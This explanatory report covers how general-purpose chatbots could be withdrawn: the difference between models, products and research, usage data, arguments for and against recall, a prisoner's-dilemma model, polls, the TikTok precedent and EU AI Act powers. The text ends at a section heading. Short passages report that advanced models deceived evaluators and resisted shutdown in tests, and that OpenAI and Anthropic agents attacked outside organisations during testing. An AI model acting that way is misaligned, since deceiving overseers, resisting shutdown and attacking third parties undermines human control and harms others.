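# Switching Off General-Purpose Chatbots: What It Would Take, Who Could Do It, and How It Differs from Halting AI Research or AI Applications

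## What can be switched off: models, products, applications and research

A general-purpose chatbot is a consumer service that answers open-ended requests in conversation. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. People use them to draft letters, write computer code, look up facts and ask about their health or money. ChatGPT launched in November 2022, and more than a billion people now use it each week.

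"Switching off" a chatbot can mean several things, which people often confuse. A company can stop running a model, the trained program that produces the answers. It can stop offering the chatbot, the product people open on their phones. Somebody can close an application, a product that uses AI for one purpose, such as a tutoring tool or a fraud detector. Or a government can limit research on new models. Each of these can happen without the others, and each needs different people to agree. Following a single question from a phone to its answer shows why.

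### From a question to an answer

A chatbot app does little more than send the user's question over the internet to the provider, the company that offers the chatbot, and display the answer. Removing the app from an app store therefore blocks only one way to reach the chatbot, since most chatbots also have a website.

The provider's servers then check who is asking, which plan that person has, how much use is left on it and roughly where the request comes from. Around this point, they also choose the model and may refuse service to people who appear to be in a given country or state, which is known as geoblocking. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reported that free Gemini accounts kept one model, Flash-Lite, from 9 October 2026 and lost two others, Flash and Pro. The app stayed open to free users throughout.

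Next the servers build the full request by adding the earlier conversation, the provider's standing instructions and sometimes web search results. They then send it to a model.

A model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. The file does nothing while it sits on a disk. To use it, the provider loads the weights into the memory of specialised chips in a data centre. The chips convert the user's request into numbers and combine these with the weights in a long series of multiplications to calculate a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. It then sends the answer back to the user.

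A provider runs many copies of the same weights at once, so there is no single machine to unplug. Rijo put the traffic through Google's APIs at nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in October 2026. Other companies' software sends requests to a model through an API, so that figure gives some idea of how much use happens outside any chatbot. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), said the company also sells a network that can join a million AI chips across several data-centre sites. A shutdown is manageable because one company controls the servers and can tell them to stop sending requests to a particular model.

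The EU's AI Act draws a line in much the same place, defining models and AI systems separately. The European Commission explains in its published answers on the Act that a model becomes part of an AI system only when somebody adds further components, such as a user interface. A chatbot's model is its weights, and the system also includes the app, the accounts and the servers' instructions.

### Training and running, hosted and open

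Training produces the weights, which are numbers. A developer feeds a model enormous quantities of text and other data, and software repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to improve the model's predictions. Training a large model takes many chips and a long time. Running a model means using the finished weights to answer requests, which ordinarily does not change them.

Companies train new models while running existing ones. In July 2026 Pichai told investors that Google had begun pre-training Gemini 4 (pre-training is the first and usually the largest stage of training), while the Gemini app, running on older models, had 950 million monthly users. A ban on new training that week would have stopped Gemini 4 without affecting the app those people were using. Closing the app would have cut them off but let the training continue. It might even have helped the training, because Pichai described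 Google as short of supply, and chips that answer questions can often train models too.

Who holds the weights matters just as much. Hosted models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and the Gemini app, run on servers that their providers control, and users never receive the weights. The provider of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download them and run the model without an account.

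Google runs Gemini on its own servers and also publishes a family of open models called Gemma, some of them small enough for a personal device. Pichai counted more than 900 million Gemma downloads by July 2026. This figure is a poor guide to how many people use the models, since one developer can download the same file many times. Google can switch off Gemini, but a copy of Gemma on someone's laptop will keep working even if Google withdraws the model.

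Some companies that don't provide chatbots hold unpublished weights of their own. MarketBeat's *Microsoft’s Copilot Daily Users Surge 5-Fold as Outage Hits Cloud Metric* cites Judson Althoff, who runs Microsoft's commercial business, as saying that Microsoft worked with Alaska Airlines on a model trained on aircraft repair codes and maintenance information, and that the airline owns the resulting weights. The airline's right to use that model does not depend on ChatGPT or Gemini staying available.

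### Four acts, and a milder fifth

An invented company, Larkspur, illustrates the distinctions. It has two hosted models, Large and Small, and one chatbot, Lark, which uses Large for paying users and Small for free users. Larkspur also has fifty business customers who use its models through the API, thirty of them using Large and twenty using Small. One of the thirty is a tutoring firm. Larkspur's researchers are training a successor to Large.

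The first four rows of the table are the four acts. The last row is rollback, which replaces the current version of a model or product with an earlier one.

| Act | What stops | What keeps running | Can it be reversed? | Who must cooperate | At Larkspur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model shutdown | One model, wherever its provider runs it | The provider's other models, and any product that can move to them | Yes, as long as the provider keeps the weights | The provider, and any cloud company that also offers the model | Large stops. Lark answers everyone with Small. Thirty customers must change models or close their tools; twenty notice nothing. |
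| Product withdrawal | The chatbot, for some or all users | The models, the API and other companies' products | Yes, if the provider keeps the weights and the accounts | The provider; if it refuses, app stores and internet companies can block some of the traffic | Lark closes. Large and Small go on serving all fifty customers. |
| Closing an application | One product with a particular purpose | The model underneath, the chatbot and all other applications | Yes, if the owner keeps its software and data | The application's owner, or the provider, which can cut off API access | The tutoring tool closes. Lark and the other forty-nine customers carry on. |
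| Research restriction | Training or development of new models, as far as the limit reaches | Models and products already in use | The rule can go; the lost time does not come back | Every developer whom the limit covers | Work on the successor stops. Lark, both models and all fifty customers carry on. |
| Rollback | The current version of a model or product | An earlier version in its place | Yes, if the provider keeps the newer version | The provider, which must still have a working earlier version | Large returns to last spring's version. Lark stays open, and its paying users and thirty customers get somewhat different answers. |

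The public can't reliably tell which of these has happened from what it sees. If Lark closes, Larkspur's AI appears to be gone, even though a bank's help page still uses Large to answer questions. Free users of Lark see no change if Large shuts down, and paying users may notice only worse answers.

Whether a shutdown can be reversed depends mostly on the weights. Stopping a model does not delete them, so a provider that has kept them can load the model again. If the provider destroys every copy, it has to train again, which would produce a similar but not identical model. Publishing the weights makes a model hard to switch off, because the provider cannot recall copies that other people hold.

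If a model is shut down, a business whose software can send requests to several companies' models may lose an afternoon of work, while one that built everything around that model may lose its product. Building with several models is becoming more common, at least among Microsoft's customers. Mint's *Microsoft posts blockbuster quarterly results riding on AI boom* reports that the number of customers building with more than one model on Foundry, Microsoft's platform for making AI software, grew fivefold in a year. Mint gave no starting number, so the growth could be from a small base.

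Real cases do not always fit one row. Google withdrew Flash and Pro from free accounts, but other accounts kept both models and the Gemini app stayed available. Geoblocking is also partial, because it withdraws a product in only one place. The terms "emergency shutdown" and "kill switch" describe how fast something is switched off and why, and they can apply to a model, a chatbot, an application or a training run.

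The names are also confusing, because "Gemini" and "Claude" each refer to both an app and a family of models. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in 2026 concerned a model. Anyone who proposes to switch off Gemini or Claude has to say whether they mean the app or the models.

### How many people use chatbots

OpenAI told reporters on 2 December 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users and over 100 million paying users, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). Weekly users had grown from 100 million in November 2023 to more than 900 million in February 2026, according to OpenAI announcements listed in a Chinese technology news item, IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026).

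The Gemini app passed one billion monthly users in October 2026, up from 650 million a year before. Someone who opens Gemini once every four weeks is included in that figure but would be missing from most weekly counts, so the two companies are further apart than their headline numbers suggest. Anthropic disclosed about 40 million customers when it went public in November, according to Mediasat, but did not separate consumers from businesses. Meta, Elon Musk's xAI and several Chinese companies also run general-purpose chatbots.

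The companies reported all these totals themselves, and the sum would not be a count of people, because many people use more than one chatbot. Outside data from the research firm Comscore suggest that American users move between chatbots fairly readily. Rijo reported that ChatGPT's share of prompts across seven assistants fell from 70% in January 2026 to 50% in June, while Gemini's rose from 17% to 30%. Comscore did not disclose how many people it had tracked, so the exact shares are somewhat uncertain.

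### Why "the chatbot" is no longer one product

In 2023, people who wanted to use ChatGPT generally went to ChatGPT itself. By late 2026, similar assistants are built into software that people open for other reasons.

Search is the largest case. Google adds AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, to its search results and offers a conversational version of search called AI Mode. By Google's count, the summaries had more than 2.5 billion monthly users in June, more than double the number it claims for the Gemini app (EconoTimes, *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users*, 2026). AI Mode had over a billion monthly users by July, according to Pichai. In October he said that Google was combining both features and traditional search into a single experience, as quoted in Business Today's *Google's Search growth slips to 12%*. Once that work is finished, it will be hard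 to distinguish the chatbot from the search engine.

ChatGPT has been moving into search. Adam Fry, who leads the consumer product at OpenAI, said that ChatGPT now handles about one search-like query for every five that Google handles. OpenAI did not explain where its figure for Google came from, or which countries and dates it covered, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. The marketing-software firm Ahrefs used mid-2025 data to estimate the share at about 12%. By either estimate, ChatGPT is a substantial search service.

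On phones, a single assistant can involve three companies. Apple released a rebuilt Siri with iOS 27 in September 2026. *Apple Releases iOS 27 With Long-Awaited Siri AI Overhaul* (International Business Times Australia) describes it as running on Apple's own models, developed with Google's Gemini technology. Some of its features need Apple's cloud servers. The Siri app also lets users switch to ChatGPT (Mendes, 2026, *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT*). Google could close the Gemini app without stopping Siri. If OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT, someone would have to decide whether that included the ChatGPT option on iPhones.

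Office software mixes suppliers more openly. Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, can pick a model automatically for routine requests, and users can choose one from OpenAI or Anthropic for harder work, according to MarketBeat. Millward (2026) reported in *Microsoft CEO Nadella Touts AI Model Choice, Resilience* that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, presents the company's products as a layer that works with any variety of models. If one OpenAI model were shut down, Copilot would probably keep running with fewer models to choose from. Closing ChatGPT would not by itself remove OpenAI's models from Copilot, because OpenAI supplies models to other companies separately from its chatbot.

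Chatbots have also begun to act without being prompted. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced agents called dots, which run continuously, watch a user's email and calendar for changes, and browse websites on their own remote computer. With permission they can sign in to the user's accounts, and some subscribers in the United States can let them make purchases if the subscribers confirm each payment, according to Mediasat. The European Commission treats agents of this kind as AI systems, typically with a general-purpose model inside, so they need no separate place in the table. But withdrawing a chatbot that includes them could interrupt a booking or purchase.

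## Who wants chatbots withdrawn, who resists, and why

Calls to take existing chatbots off the market are much rarer than calls to slow the development of AI, which were common in 2026. In one of the plainest, *Large language models don't need a pause on research*, Sutcliffe (2023) asked for an immediate product recall of ChatGPT and its competitors. The Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs, an American nonprofit, published her essay but noted that the views were hers and not necessarily its own.

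### The case for withdrawal

Sutcliffe was responding to a proposal for a six-month pause in AI research. She thought a pause missed the point because the companies had already put a faulty product on the market. She compared withdrawing chatbots to Toyota's recall of 8.1 million cars because the gas pedal could stick in the floor mat, which she says cost $3.2 billion. She thought a chatbot recall would be far simpler, since three companies would take down software that was making them no money. A coalition of citizens, academics, regulators and companies would then agree on what was acceptable, and the chatbots could return once they met that standard.

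The claim about money is now outdated. If ChatGPT's 100 million paying users spent an average of $10 a month (a made-up figure for illustration), they would bring in $12 billion a year. Her main point still holds, because a product can make a lot of money and still be unsafe. But a recall would no longer be cheap, and the companies would have far more reason to fight it.

Some of the most serious allegations concern children. Megan Garcia of Orlando said that her 14-year-old son died by suicide after romantic conversations with a chatbot from Character.AI, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times. She sued the company and settled early in 2026, so no court ruled on whether the chatbot caused his death. Character.AI specialises in conversations with invented characters, so the case is a better argument for closing that kind of application than for closing ChatGPT.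 However, Florida has since sued OpenAI over similar dangers.

Other critics worry that people will come to depend on chatbots, and there is some experimental evidence for this. *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students. Students who had used an unrestricted chatbot scored 17% lower in maths tests after they lost access to it. A version designed as a tutor, which helped students work through problems instead of giving them solutions, did little or no such harm.

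A less common objection is to the chatbot as a type of product. In *What if AI systems weren’t chatbots?*, Venkit, Gautam and Ghosh (2026) argue that conversation is not a neutral way to present AI and that its spread is reshaping social, economic and legal systems. Someone who agrees with them could want chatbots gone and still welcome AI in translation software or medical imaging.

Another argument for withdrawing chatbots is catastrophic risk. The *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) from AIPI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, says that advanced models have deceived evaluators and resisted shutdown in controlled tests, and that the abilities that speed up drug discovery also make cyberattacks and biological weapons easier.

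The risk of AI agents acting on their own is a better argument for restricting models than for closing chatbots. *Politico*, a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, describes how OpenAI's agents attacked the website Hugging Face during the company's own tests. Closing ChatGPT would not have prevented that. Withdrawing chatbots would do more to stop people from using them to help commit crimes, a danger that worries Americans more. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own.

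### The case against withdrawal

The simplest objection to withdrawing chatbots is that people find them useful. Pew Research Center (2026) found that about four in ten American adults use them to look for information and 38% of employed adults use them for tasks at work. One in ten adults uses them for emotional support, a figure that supporters and opponents of withdrawal could both cite. Chatterji and colleagues found in *How people use ChatGPT* that about 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025, and that use was growing faster in lower-income countries. Withdrawal would fall hardest on people who use a free chatbot because they cannot easily pay for a tutor or a lawyer.

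In *Should GPT exist?* (February 2023), Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, set out a fuller case against withdrawal. He admits that much of his motive is curiosity, since something other than a human can now hold a conversation and he wants to learn from it. He also fears that if experts demand removal every time a chatbot is rude or wrong, the public will stop listening before a serious danger arrives. And he asks how anyone would enforce a ban without the kind of policing used in the war on drugs.

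Aaronson suggested that wonder should outweigh fear until chatbots do at least 0.001% of the harm that people accept from cars, power saws and toasters. He believed at the time that ChatGPT had killed nobody, which is harder to assume of chatbots now, given Garcia's account and Florida's lawsuit. His threshold is also low. Cars kill more than a million people a year worldwide, and 0.001% of that is about a dozen deaths. A supporter of withdrawal could accept Aaronson's test and argue that chatbots already fail it.

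Aaronson's comparison with nuclear power is harder to answer. Activists who opposed nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s were sure they were preventing disaster, but in his view they caused the world to burn more fossil fuel. People who lose a chatbot will also turn to something else, and it may be worse. A teenager cut off from ChatGPT might go back to a textbook or find a chatbot with no safeguards.

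Opponents of strict rules also warn that such rules would let China take the lead. This argument is mostly about developing AI, and it is somewhat weaker for chatbots. Google could close the Gemini app and still offer its models to hospitals, laboratories and the armed forces. Withdrawing chatbots could still affect development, because subscriptions help pay for the next model. Some users might also switch to Chinese chatbots, which would undermine a policy meant to protect them.

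Finally, a company can often fix a fault without withdrawing the product. It can check users' ages, block certain conversations or change how the chatbot helps, as the designers of the Turkish tutor did. Jane Bambauer, a law professor at the University of Florida, told the Wall Street Journal that hasty laws could stifle legitimate uses, because nobody yet understands what the technology is doing to society.

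Sutcliffe could accept most of these repairs. Her recall is supposed to end with the chatbots back on the market, so the disagreement is over whether people should keep using them in the meantime. Toyota's engineers knew what was wrong with the floor mats and could tell when they had fixed it, but there is no agreed test for when a chatbot is safe enough to return, so a recall could last forever. Aaronson raised the same problem when he wrote that the critics might never be satisfied. Supporters of a recall need such a test, and Sutcliffe offers only a process for agreeing on one. The companies should also be concerned, because they are selling chatbots without one.

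### Why a provider will not withdraw alone

A provider that closes its chatbot loses subscription and advertising revenue, and its users lose the habit of returning every day. Selling shares to the public adds pressure to keep the chatbot running. Anthropic's executives would have to explain a withdrawal to shareholders who bought in only in November. Kommersant reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because of safety concerns, but OpenAI still has private investors who expect a return.

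Liability can give companies a reason to withdraw chatbots. A company that expects to lose lawsuits may decide that serving some users, such as children, costs more than those users bring in. This usually leads to a partial withdrawal. Providers have also been willing to pause the training of new models, which leaves their existing chatbots available and earning revenue.

Even a company that thinks the whole industry would be better off without chatbots has little reason to withdraw its own first. Suppose Larkspur, the invented company behind the chatbot Lark, has a single competitor, Fenwick, whose chatbot is called Wren. Each chatbot has a million users and brings in $15 million a year. Each company also earns $20 million a year from business customers, whatever happens to the chatbots.

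Both companies expect chatbots to lead to lawsuits, stricter laws and lost trust, which affect the whole industry whichever chatbot is to blame. For every million people who use either chatbot, each company expects to lose $10 million a year.

With both chatbots open, there are two million users, so each company makes 20 + 15 − 20 = $15 million. If Larkspur closes Lark, and 800,000 of its users move to Wren while the other 200,000 give up chatbots, Wren has 1.8 million users and brings in $27 million. Fenwick then makes 20 + 27 − 18 = $29 million. Larkspur makes 20 − 18 = $2 million, because it has lost its subscribers and still suffers from the trouble that Wren causes. If both chatbots close, there is no trouble and each company keeps its $20 million.

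| Yearly profit, in millions of dollars | Fenwick keeps Wren open | Fenwick closes Wren |
|---|---|---|
| **Larkspur keeps Lark open** | Larkspur 15, Fenwick 15 | Larkspur 29, Fenwick 2 |
| **Larkspur closes Lark** | Larkspur 2, Fenwick 29 | Larkspur 20, Fenwick 20 |

Larkspur makes more money by keeping Lark open, whatever Fenwick does. It makes $15 million instead of $2 million if Wren is open, and $29 million instead of $20 million if Wren is closed. Fenwick faces the same choice, so both companies stay open and make $15 million each, though they would make $20 million each if both closed. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Closing Lark alone would also do the public little good, since the number of people using chatbots would fall by only a tenth.

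A law that closed both chatbots would raise each company's profit from 15 to 20, so Larkspur might even lobby for it. A private agreement would be less stable, because either company could make 29 by breaking it. It might also be illegal. Kommersant points out that an agreement between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to slow development could look like collusion under American antitrust law. An agreement to withdraw their chatbots would raise the same problem.

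These results depend heavily on how much harm the companies expect. If each expects to lose only $5 million for every million users, each makes $25 million with both chatbots open and $20 million with both closed. Larkspur would still do much worse by closing alone, making only $11 million, but now both companies would also oppose the law. So a company's refusal to close first is very weak evidence of whether chatbots are harmful, because it would refuse whether it expected much harm or little.

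The law also has to cover every chatbot. Suppose it closes Lark and Wren, but 1.6 million of their users move to a third chatbot abroad. At the original $10 million, Larkspur and Fenwick would make $4 million each, far less than if nobody had acted. Real users seem willing to move, judging by Comscore's figures for American users.

Business customers care relatively little about whether a chatbot is withdrawn, as long as the API stays open. The tutoring firm that uses Larkspur's models might even gain from losing a free competitor, though it might worry that Larkspur would raise API prices to make up for the lost subscriptions. It would resist a shutdown of the model itself much harder, unless it could easily switch to another company's model.

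### Whether users would miss them

Chatbot users may not all oppose withdrawal, even though most chose to sign up, because people sometimes use a product they wish did not exist. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues found this among TikTok and Instagram users in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024; published in the American Economic Review in 2025).

They ran the experiment in 2023 with more than 1,000 American college students. It had three steps:

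1. They asked each student how much money they would need to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else carried on as usual. TikTok users wanted $55 on average.
2. They asked for a price again, this time supposing that the researchers had offered all the other participants at the university money to deactivate too. The average fell to $39, because TikTok is less fun when fewer friends are on it.
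3. They offered to deactivate the accounts of all the participants at the university, including the student's own. Students could ask for payment or offer to pay for this to happen. On average, TikTok users offered to pay $24.

For Instagram, the averages were $47, $37 and an offer to pay $6. Sixty per cent of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users were willing to pay for everyone to leave.

The students had a reason to state their true price, because the researchers compared it with a randomly chosen offer to decide what happened. Asking for too much risked missing a deal they would have liked, and asking for too little risked getting stuck with one they disliked. The third step was less certain to happen, since the researchers promised to carry it out only if they recruited two-thirds of the students at a university. Participants in the Instagram survey put the chance of that at about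 45%.

The difference between $55 and −$24 comes from what each question compares. Write u(1, X) for what the product is worth to a person who uses it while a share X of other people also use it, and u(0, X) for what that person's life is worth without it while the others carry on. If nobody has the product, set the value at zero. For a free product:

- individual surplus = u(1, X) − u(0, X)
- product market surplus = u(1, X)

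The usual way to value a product measures individual surplus, which is how much a person gains by using it when others already do. If being left out is miserable, this surplus is large even when the product itself makes the person worse off. Bursztyn and colleagues use the term "product market trap" for cases where people use a product they would prefer didn't exist. The most common reason these users gave for staying was fear of missing out. Users of map apps, which create much less of this pressure, placed a large positive value on the product's existence.

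Only 57% of the students who began the TikTok survey and 46% of those who began the Instagram survey chose to take part in the deactivation study, and people who dislike their own habits may have been more likely to agree. The results show that such traps exist but are a poor guide to how many TikTok users worldwide are in one.

The closest study of chatbots concerns schooling. Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues used a similar method, with real money, to ask parents of teenagers how much they would pay for their child to have a three-month premium subscription, worth $60, to a leading AI model. Parents gave a price for each of four situations, in which 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI. The average price was more than 60% higher at 80% than at 20%.

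The researchers also told some of the 993 parents in the main experiment about the fall in test scores among the Turkish students. These parents became much more pessimistic about AI's effect on their children's skills, but offered almost exactly as much for the subscription as the others. Hearing about the fall did increase their support for a ban. When the researchers asked, "Would you prefer if no student was allowed to use AI tools", with students learning as they did before, 57% of these parents said yes, against 44% of the others.

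This resembles the TikTok result, in that many parents would buy AI for their own child but prefer that no child had it. The evidence is weaker, though. The question about a ban was a plain yes or no, with no money at stake, and about half of the applicants failed a comprehension question and could not take part. The parents were also choosing for their children in a competition for grades. Asking ChatGPT for a recipe does not leave anyone else worse off, so for much everyday use a chatbot is probably closer to a map app than to TikTok. A trap is more likely where people compete, as in exams or job applications.

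Chatbots could also leave people worse off by drawing them away from something better. *Braess's Paradox of Generative AI* (2025), named after the finding that a new road can slow everyone's journey, models this mathematically. In the model, people choose between a chatbot and a question-and-answer forum that improves as more of them use it. The chatbot's owner decides when to pay for new training so as to earn the most.

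Suppose the forum is worth 10 to each person while everyone uses it, and a new chatbot is worth 11. People leave, and the forum's value drops to 4. The chatbot's owner can then save on training and let the chatbot's value fall to 7. People will still prefer it to the forum, but they now have 7 instead of the original 10. These numbers are invented, but the paper proves that the owner's most profitable plan can leave users worse off than they would be without the chatbot. One person quitting the chatbot won't restore the forum. Closing the chatbot might not restore it quickly either, if the people who used to answer questions have found other things to do.

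### What pollsters have asked

Polls in 2026 found a great deal of worry about AI, but they asked mostly about its development. In October, 64% of Americans said that AI was developing "too fast" (Scripps News, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026), a view people can hold without supporting any particular policy.

Support for stopping development depends a lot on how the question is worded. When the Quinnipiac University Poll gave Americans four options in September, 30% chose "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated" and 47% preferred to slow down. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), very few people wanted to stop AI completely, partly because most thought the United States had to compete with China.

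Politico's pollster, Public First, offered a starker choice in the same month. Respondents could say that AI was already good enough and development should pause to reduce the risks, or that development should continue because the benefits were significant. In the United States, 48% chose the pause, 31% chose to continue and 22% did not know, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reported that support for the pause ranged from 45.1% to 50.8% across six Western countries.

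A larger majority agrees when the question is milder. In Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025), 67% of Americans favoured "a temporary pause on developing AI systems that can outperform humans at most tasks" until regulations were stronger. Respondents were told that experts had proposed the idea, but were not told of anything that people would give up.

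None of these polls included a question about whether companies should withdraw the chatbots that people already use, so none of them can show that the public wants this. A person could support every one of these pauses and still use ChatGPT. The wording of the Politico question almost encourages that combination, since the reason it gives for pausing is that today's AI is good enough.

Opinion is more divided when polls ask about products. In March, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked American voters, "are artificial intelligence programs like ChatGPT good for America or bad for America?" Each answer got 39%. The balance had shifted sharply since July 2025, when 48% said good and 28% said bad. The poll doesn't measure support for a ban, though, since people often think something is bad for the country without wanting to ban it.

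In an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll, 57% of Americans said AI is bad for society and 50% said it is good for them personally, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. People in a collective trap might well answer this way, but so might contented users who worry about other people's jobs.

The closest comparison for a product ban is social media. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 56% of American adults would support banning under-16s from social media sites, with 21% opposed and 23% unsure. That ban would not apply to the adults surveyed, so a proposal to take away their own chatbots would probably get less support.

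### What legislators and governments stand to gain

Legislators hear a lot of concern about AI but feel little pressure to act on it. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported that 27% of American voters thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. That was in early summer, before industry insiders issued warnings in the autumn. A legislator who closed ChatGPT would immediately annoy many voters, and few of the others would give them credit for preventing a disaster.

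Protecting children is a much easier cause, because a withdrawal limited to one age group has a clear purpose and leaves most voters' accounts alone. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, took it up with an AI bill of rights that included protections for minors. The bill passed the state senate but still died in the house, where the speaker sided with President Trump and said that the federal government should handle AI. Edward Longe of the James Madison Institute told the Wall Street Journal that a separate 2024 Florida law, which bars children under 14 from opening social media accounts, has led some companies to remove such accounts.

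National governments also have to weigh economic and military competition. Trump's executive order of December 2025 called for a "minimally burdensome" national standard on the ground that AI companies must be free to innovate. The EU has almost no providers of the most advanced models, according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, so European governments have less to lose in company profits. But the EU has spent the past year trying to catch up, and its citizens and businesses rely on American products. Shutting those products down would hurt European users immediately, and any European replacement would take years to build.

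### The TikTok ban

A government can win the legal right to close a popular product and then decline to use it, as the United States did with TikTok. In April 2024 Congress passed a law that gave TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, until 19 January 2025 to sell the app's American business. After that date, app stores and hosting companies that continued to serve TikTok would face fines of up to $5,000 per user. The law did not punish users. On 17 January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld it without dissent in *TikTok v. Garland*, accepting the government's concern that China could obtain data on some 170 million Americans.

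TikTok shut off its American service on the evening of 18 January and began restoring it roughly 14 hours later, after President-elect Donald Trump promised to delay enforcement. On his first day in office, Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. He extended the delay several times during 2025, although the law allowed only one extension, of up to 90 days, and only if a sale was well advanced. A deal that moved the American app into a joint venture, with ByteDance as a minority owner, closed in January 2026, a year after the deadline.

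TikTok had several advantages in resisting a ban that a chatbot would share. Its users would have noticed a ban within seconds, but they could not see the danger to their data. Trump had also credited the app with helping him reach young voters. People use ChatGPT and Gemini for work more than they used TikTok, so a president might find a ban on them even harder to enforce.

The law still had some effect without enforcement. Apple and Google kept TikTok out of their American app stores until mid-February, weeks after the service had returned, and restored it only after the Justice Department assured them they would not face penalties. They had reason to be cautious, because fines of $5,000 for each of 170 million users could in theory have reached $850 billion.

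## Which authorities can order a withdrawal under existing law

Congress wrote the TikTok law with one company in mind, but no such law exists for ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. An authority that wants to withdraw one of them must use broader laws, such as those on product safety, privacy, trade or advertising. Some of these laws can make a chatbot unavailable across a country within a day, while others take years or depend on the company's willingness to obey.

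### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, as *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported. "Block" is a little strong, because the current text of Article 93 (AI Act Service Desk) allows the European Commission to "request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

Article 3 defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, but not for models. Withdrawal means keeping a system that is still in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall means getting a system back from the organisations that already use it, taking it out of service, or disabling it. The distinction is less clear for a hosted chatbot than for a physical product, because the provider can do both at once by refusing requests from Europe. A narrow withdrawal might only turn away new users. A provider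 can withdraw an open-weight model but cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

A case would normally go through these steps:

1. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, sends the provider a request for information.
2. If the answers are not enough, or if independent scientists warn of a serious risk, the office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can demand access through the API or ask for the source code.
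3. The office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce a risk that affects the EU as a whole, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case.
4. The Commission requests a measure under Article 93.
5. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it under Article 101. The maximum is 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

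Under Article 93, the Commission must carry out an evaluation before it requests measures to reduce a risk, but not before it requests a withdrawal. A withdrawal request must still be "necessary and appropriate", and a court would probably expect some evidence of that.

A refusal therefore leads to a fine, and neither Article 93 nor Article 101 requires internet companies to block the model. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be 3%, or €600 million. If it earned more than that from Europeans, it might be tempted to pay and carry on, although it would risk further fines. Small companies have less choice. Larkspur, the invented company behind Lark, takes in about $35 million a year. Because 3% of that is only about $1 million, the €15 million maximum applies instead, and a fine of that size could close the company.

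The provider can see the Commission's preliminary findings and respond before any fine. It can then challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. A determined provider could probably stay on the market for years this way.

The AI Office may have a stronger power over a chatbot than over the model behind it. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the office also oversees AI systems whose provider built the underlying model, a group that includes ChatGPT, Claude and the Gemini app. As originally passed, the Act gave the office the powers of a market surveillance authority over such systems. These authorities police product safety in Europe and can order a withdrawal or recall and prohibit a product if its maker does nothing. Nobody has yet tested these powers against a major chatbot.

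So far the Commission has requested information. The first requests went out in August 2026, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and on the 29th according to Mondaq. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules and to summarise their training data. Other requests concerned security, outside testing and monitoring of models already in use. According to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, the Commission later named OpenAI and Anthropic among the recipients. Both companies' agents had attacked other organisations during tests.

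Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to those attacks. Some say it covers only models on the market, and the models involved in the attacks were still being tested. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who accepts that the rules don't apply during testing, but argues that they apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market. Constantin (2026) also reported the dispute in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The dispute matters less for a chatbot withdrawal, because ChatGPT and Claude are plainly on the market.

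On 6 November the AI Office sent both companies more questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told journalists that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said that requests for information always come first and that investigations were also possible. The October headlines about an EU "investigation" therefore overstated how far the process had gone, and any withdrawal would still be several steps away.

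Other companies can also start a case. According to Mondaq, a business that builds on another company's model can complain to the AI Office about the model's provider. The tutoring firm that uses Larkspur's API could do this, but it would risk losing access to the API.

### Data-protection orders

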